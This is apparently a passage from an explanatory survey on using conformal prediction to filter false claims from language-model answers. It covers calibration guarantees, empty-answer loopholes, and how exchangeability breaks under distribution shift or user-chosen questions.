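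Suppose an answer has five claims, scored 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and only the claim scored 3 is false. Any threshold that removes the false claim also removes the true claims scored 2 and 1. How much of an answer remains therefore depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. In the experiments, the best practical score counted how many of five other sampled answers contained the claim.

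Mohri and Hashimoto applied this to GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three collections. Before filtering, fewer than a third of its short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. The share of answers without errors rose by about 15 percentage points on both search-engine questions and mathematics problems, with about a quarter of the claims removed from the former and a tenth from the latter. Each test had only 25 held-out questions, so the share varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

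Steps in a mathematical solution depend on one another, so removing one can make the next meaningless even if it is true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found two further problems with the original filter. Its answers were less reliable when they were about people who were probably rare in the training text, because the guarantee holds only on average. It also removed too much. To meet a 90% guarantee, it deleted nearly the whole answer to a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine.

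To keep more claims, they trained a combination of four scores, which raised the average share of claims kept on medical questions from 24% to 39% with the same 90% guarantee. They also let the guaranteed probability vary between questions, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer. The vaccine answer then kept almost all of its claims, with a stated probability of 63% that none of the remaining claims were false. Across the medical questions, most of the stated probabilities were between 50% and 85%, and they closely matched how often the answers were free of errors.

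The method now outputs a probability, so its guarantee is about calibration. Among answers with a stated probability in a chosen interval, such as 70–80%, the average stated probability equals the share of those answers that contain no false claims. The guarantee can also hold within groups of questions chosen in advance. As with binning, it covers a limited number of intervals rather than every exact probability.

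More recent tests show that a factuality guarantee can mean little on its own. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers models that receive reference documents with each question. At high levels of guaranteed factuality, the filter often removed everything, and an empty answer counts as correct. For example, if 90 of 100 answers count as correct and 30 are empty, only 60 of the 70 non-empty answers are free of false claims, or 86%. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many answers are non-empty and how many still contain enough information to answer the question. They also found that small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

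Conformal methods can work with few labelled examples. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) used language models to select relevant passages from texts. With 100 labelled examples, average coverage was within one percentage point of the target on seven datasets, though the paper notes that coverage varies with the size of the held-out set.

### When the data change or users choose the questions

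The guarantee fails if new cases are not exchangeable with the held-out ones. Suppose a threshold gives 90% coverage on ordinary photographs, and blurring them doubles the share of true labels that score above it. Coverage then falls to 80%, and the prediction sets may show no sign of the drop. Chen and colleagues found that factuality guarantees also broke down when the questions changed or when the researchers added distracting material. They concluded that the held-out data must closely match the cases that arise in use.

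Consecutive words of a text are not exchangeable either. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023), which builds prediction sets for the next word, cites a result that dependence between cases can lower the guaranteed coverage by an amount that is hard to know or bound. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that even if the sets for single words had the right coverage, whole answers would not be guaranteed to be correct.

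If only the mix of inputs changes, and the frequency of each label at a given input stays the same, we can correct for the change by giving more weight to held-out cases of the kinds that have become more common. Gupta and colleagues prove that binning stays calibrated after such a change if the right weights are known and bounded. If the weights have to be estimated, the guarantee holds only in the limit, as the estimates approach the right weights. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) uses weighted thresholds for more general changes, and the loss of coverage depends on how different the old and new cases are.

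Weights are harder to choose when users decide what to ask. A filter tested on a mixture of well-known and obscure people has a 90% guarantee for that mixture, but one user may ask only about obscure people. Users may also decide whether to rely on an output after seeing it. Someone who acts only on sets with a single label, for example, has no guarantee for those sets. In the extreme case, a user who finds a question the model always answers wrongly and keeps asking it gets zero coverage.
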